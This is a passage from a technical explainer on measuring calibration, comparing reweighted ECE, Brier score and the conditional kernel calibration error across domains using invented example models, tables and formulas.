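Yang and colleagues compare different models or settings on the same questions. Using their weights to compare one model in two domains goes beyond the paper. Only reweighting carries over directly, because two domains share no questions and therefore no outcomes or candidates.

The formula is the same, with a as the model's accuracy in each domain. The table shows Model B's ECE in both domains at several target accuracies.

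| Target accuracy | ECE, familiar domain | ECE, unfamiliar domain | Better domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.270 | 0.260 | Unfamiliar |
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.087 | Unfamiliar |
| 0.7 | 0.089 | 0.060 | Unfamiliar |
| 0.8 | 0.060 | 0.087 | Familiar |
| 0.9 | 0.093 | 0.173 | Familiar |

The unfamiliar domain looks better calibrated at target accuracies below about 0.75, and the familiar domain looks better calibrated above that. Neither 0.6 nor 0.8 is the correct target. The model's accuracy in either domain is an obvious choice, but the two accuracies, 0.4 and 0.8, are on opposite sides of 0.75, so a researcher who reported a single target could get either result.

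At the middle target accuracies, Model B's reweighted ECE is better in the unfamiliar domain, even though its AUROC, which reweighting doesn't change, is worse there (0.67 against 0.84). Reweighted ECE depends on how well the model's overall confidence matches the target accuracy, and Model B's confidence in the unfamiliar domain matches a target of 0.7 quite well.

The Brier score is easier to handle, because at any target accuracy it depends only on the mean squared errors on right and on wrong answers. For Model B, these are 0.049 and 0.334 in the familiar domain, and 0.106 and 0.399 in the unfamiliar one. Both errors are lower in the familiar domain, so its Brier score is better at every target accuracy.

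The comparison between the two models is less clear in the unfamiliar domain. Model A's errors are 0.0225 on right answers and 0.7225 on wrong ones, so it does better than Model B on right answers and much worse on wrong ones. Model A therefore has the better Brier score only when the target accuracy is above about 0.79. Reporting the two errors separately lets readers see whether the choice of target matters. For ECE, a plot over a range of targets shows this.

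The exchangeability assumption is also harder to defend between domains than between models. Two models in the same domain face the same questions and usually the same grader. A reweighted score for medicine at 80% accuracy describes a hypothetical set of questions, with the same types of right and wrong answers as the real set but in different proportions. Easier medical questions might produce quite different confidences. If a benchmark is large enough, a researcher can select easier or harder questions from each domain and check whether the model's ECE at the new accuracy matches the reweighted one. The selection should use difficulty ratings that don't depend on this model's answers, to avoid the artefact described in the section on ECE.

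### Holding accuracy at each confidence level fixed

There are two ways to break down the joint distribution of confidence and correctness. Lerch and colleagues take both from a 1987 paper by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler:

$$\Pr(c,z) = \Pr(z)\,\Pr(c\mid z) = \Pr(c)\,\Pr(z\mid c)$$

ACE reweighting uses the first breakdown: it changes how often the model is right, Pr(z), and keeps the distribution of confidence on right and wrong answers, Pr(c | z). One can instead change how often the model uses each confidence level, Pr(c), and keep the accuracy at each level, Pr(z | c). Lerch and colleagues consider it safer to group forecasts by their stated value than by outcome, because a calibrated forecast then stays calibrated.

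Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, use this approach to define the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE), which they designed to rank models by calibration without depending much on how their confidence is distributed. In a toy example, a model predicts an event with probability 0.3 in some cases and 0.6 in others, but the true probability is always 0.5. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so ECE can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2 depending on how often the model makes each prediction, while the CKCE is always 0.1.

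With only a few distinct confidence values, and the simplest settings, CKCE for right and wrong answers reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKCE} = 2\sum_{c}\,(\mathrm{acc}_c - c)^2$$

The sum runs over the confidence values the model uses and weights each value equally, however many answers have it. The factor of 2 appears because the measure counts both the error in the probability of being right and the equal error in the probability of being wrong.

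When confidence varies continuously, CKCE uses a function called a kernel to measure how similar two predictions are, and estimates accuracy at each confidence level mostly from answers with similar confidence. This replaces the sharp edges of bins with a smooth transition. CKCE then measures how far the estimated relationship between confidence and accuracy is from perfect calibration.

The simple formula gives these values for the invented models:

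| Model | CKCE, familiar domain | CKCE, unfamiliar domain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.289 |

Model A has lower CKCE and lower raw ECE in both domains. The ranking does not reverse in the unfamiliar domain, because CKCE compares each confidence with the model's accuracy at that level. It removes the effect of the mix of confidences but not of accuracy. If Model B gave the same confidences as in the familiar domain while its accuracy fell to 0.40, its accuracy at both confidence levels would fall too, and its CKCE would rise from 0.015 to 0.32.

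CKCE is therefore most useful when domains differ in how often a model is confident but not in how accurate it is at each confidence level. Suppose answers with confidence 0.9 are right 80% of the time in both law and trivia, and answers with confidence 0.5 are right 50% of the time in both, but the model uses 0.5 much more often in law. Its accuracy and ECE are both lower in law, while its CKCE is the same in the two domains. That is the right result for someone who wants to know whether a confidence of 0.9 is equally trustworthy in both.

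In a simulation, Moskvichev and Sejdinovic changed only the inputs given to a fixed, miscalibrated model. CKCE stayed nearly constant while ECE varied considerably. They also tested three image classifiers and a predictor that gave every class the same probability. All the metrics they compared ranked these four in the same order on the full set of 10,000 images. On random samples of 500 images, CKCE recovered this order in 700 of 1,000 trials. A related kernel measure, which unlike CKCE depends on the distribution of confidence, did so in just over half.

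These tests did not include language models, and the predictor that gave every class the same probability ranked first for calibration. Like ECE, CKCE gives a perfect score to a model whose confidence always equals its base rate. Weighting each confidence level equally can also mislead. If a model is badly miscalibrated on five answers with confidence 0.2 and almost perfectly calibrated on 500 with confidence 0.9, the five can determine its score, although a user would rarely see such an answer.

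In practice, the estimator partly prevents this through regularisation, which pulls uncertain estimates toward zero. With the simplest kernel, it multiplies the gap at each confidence level by s/(s + λ), where s is the share of answers at that level and λ is the regularisation strength. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic set λ to the number of answers raised to the power −1/4, which is 0.18 for 1,000 answers. A level with 5% of the answers then keeps about 22% of its gap, and one with half of them keeps 74%. This reduces noise from rare levels, but it also makes the score depend on the distribution of confidence again. The score also depends on sample size, so domains should be compared using the same number of questions.
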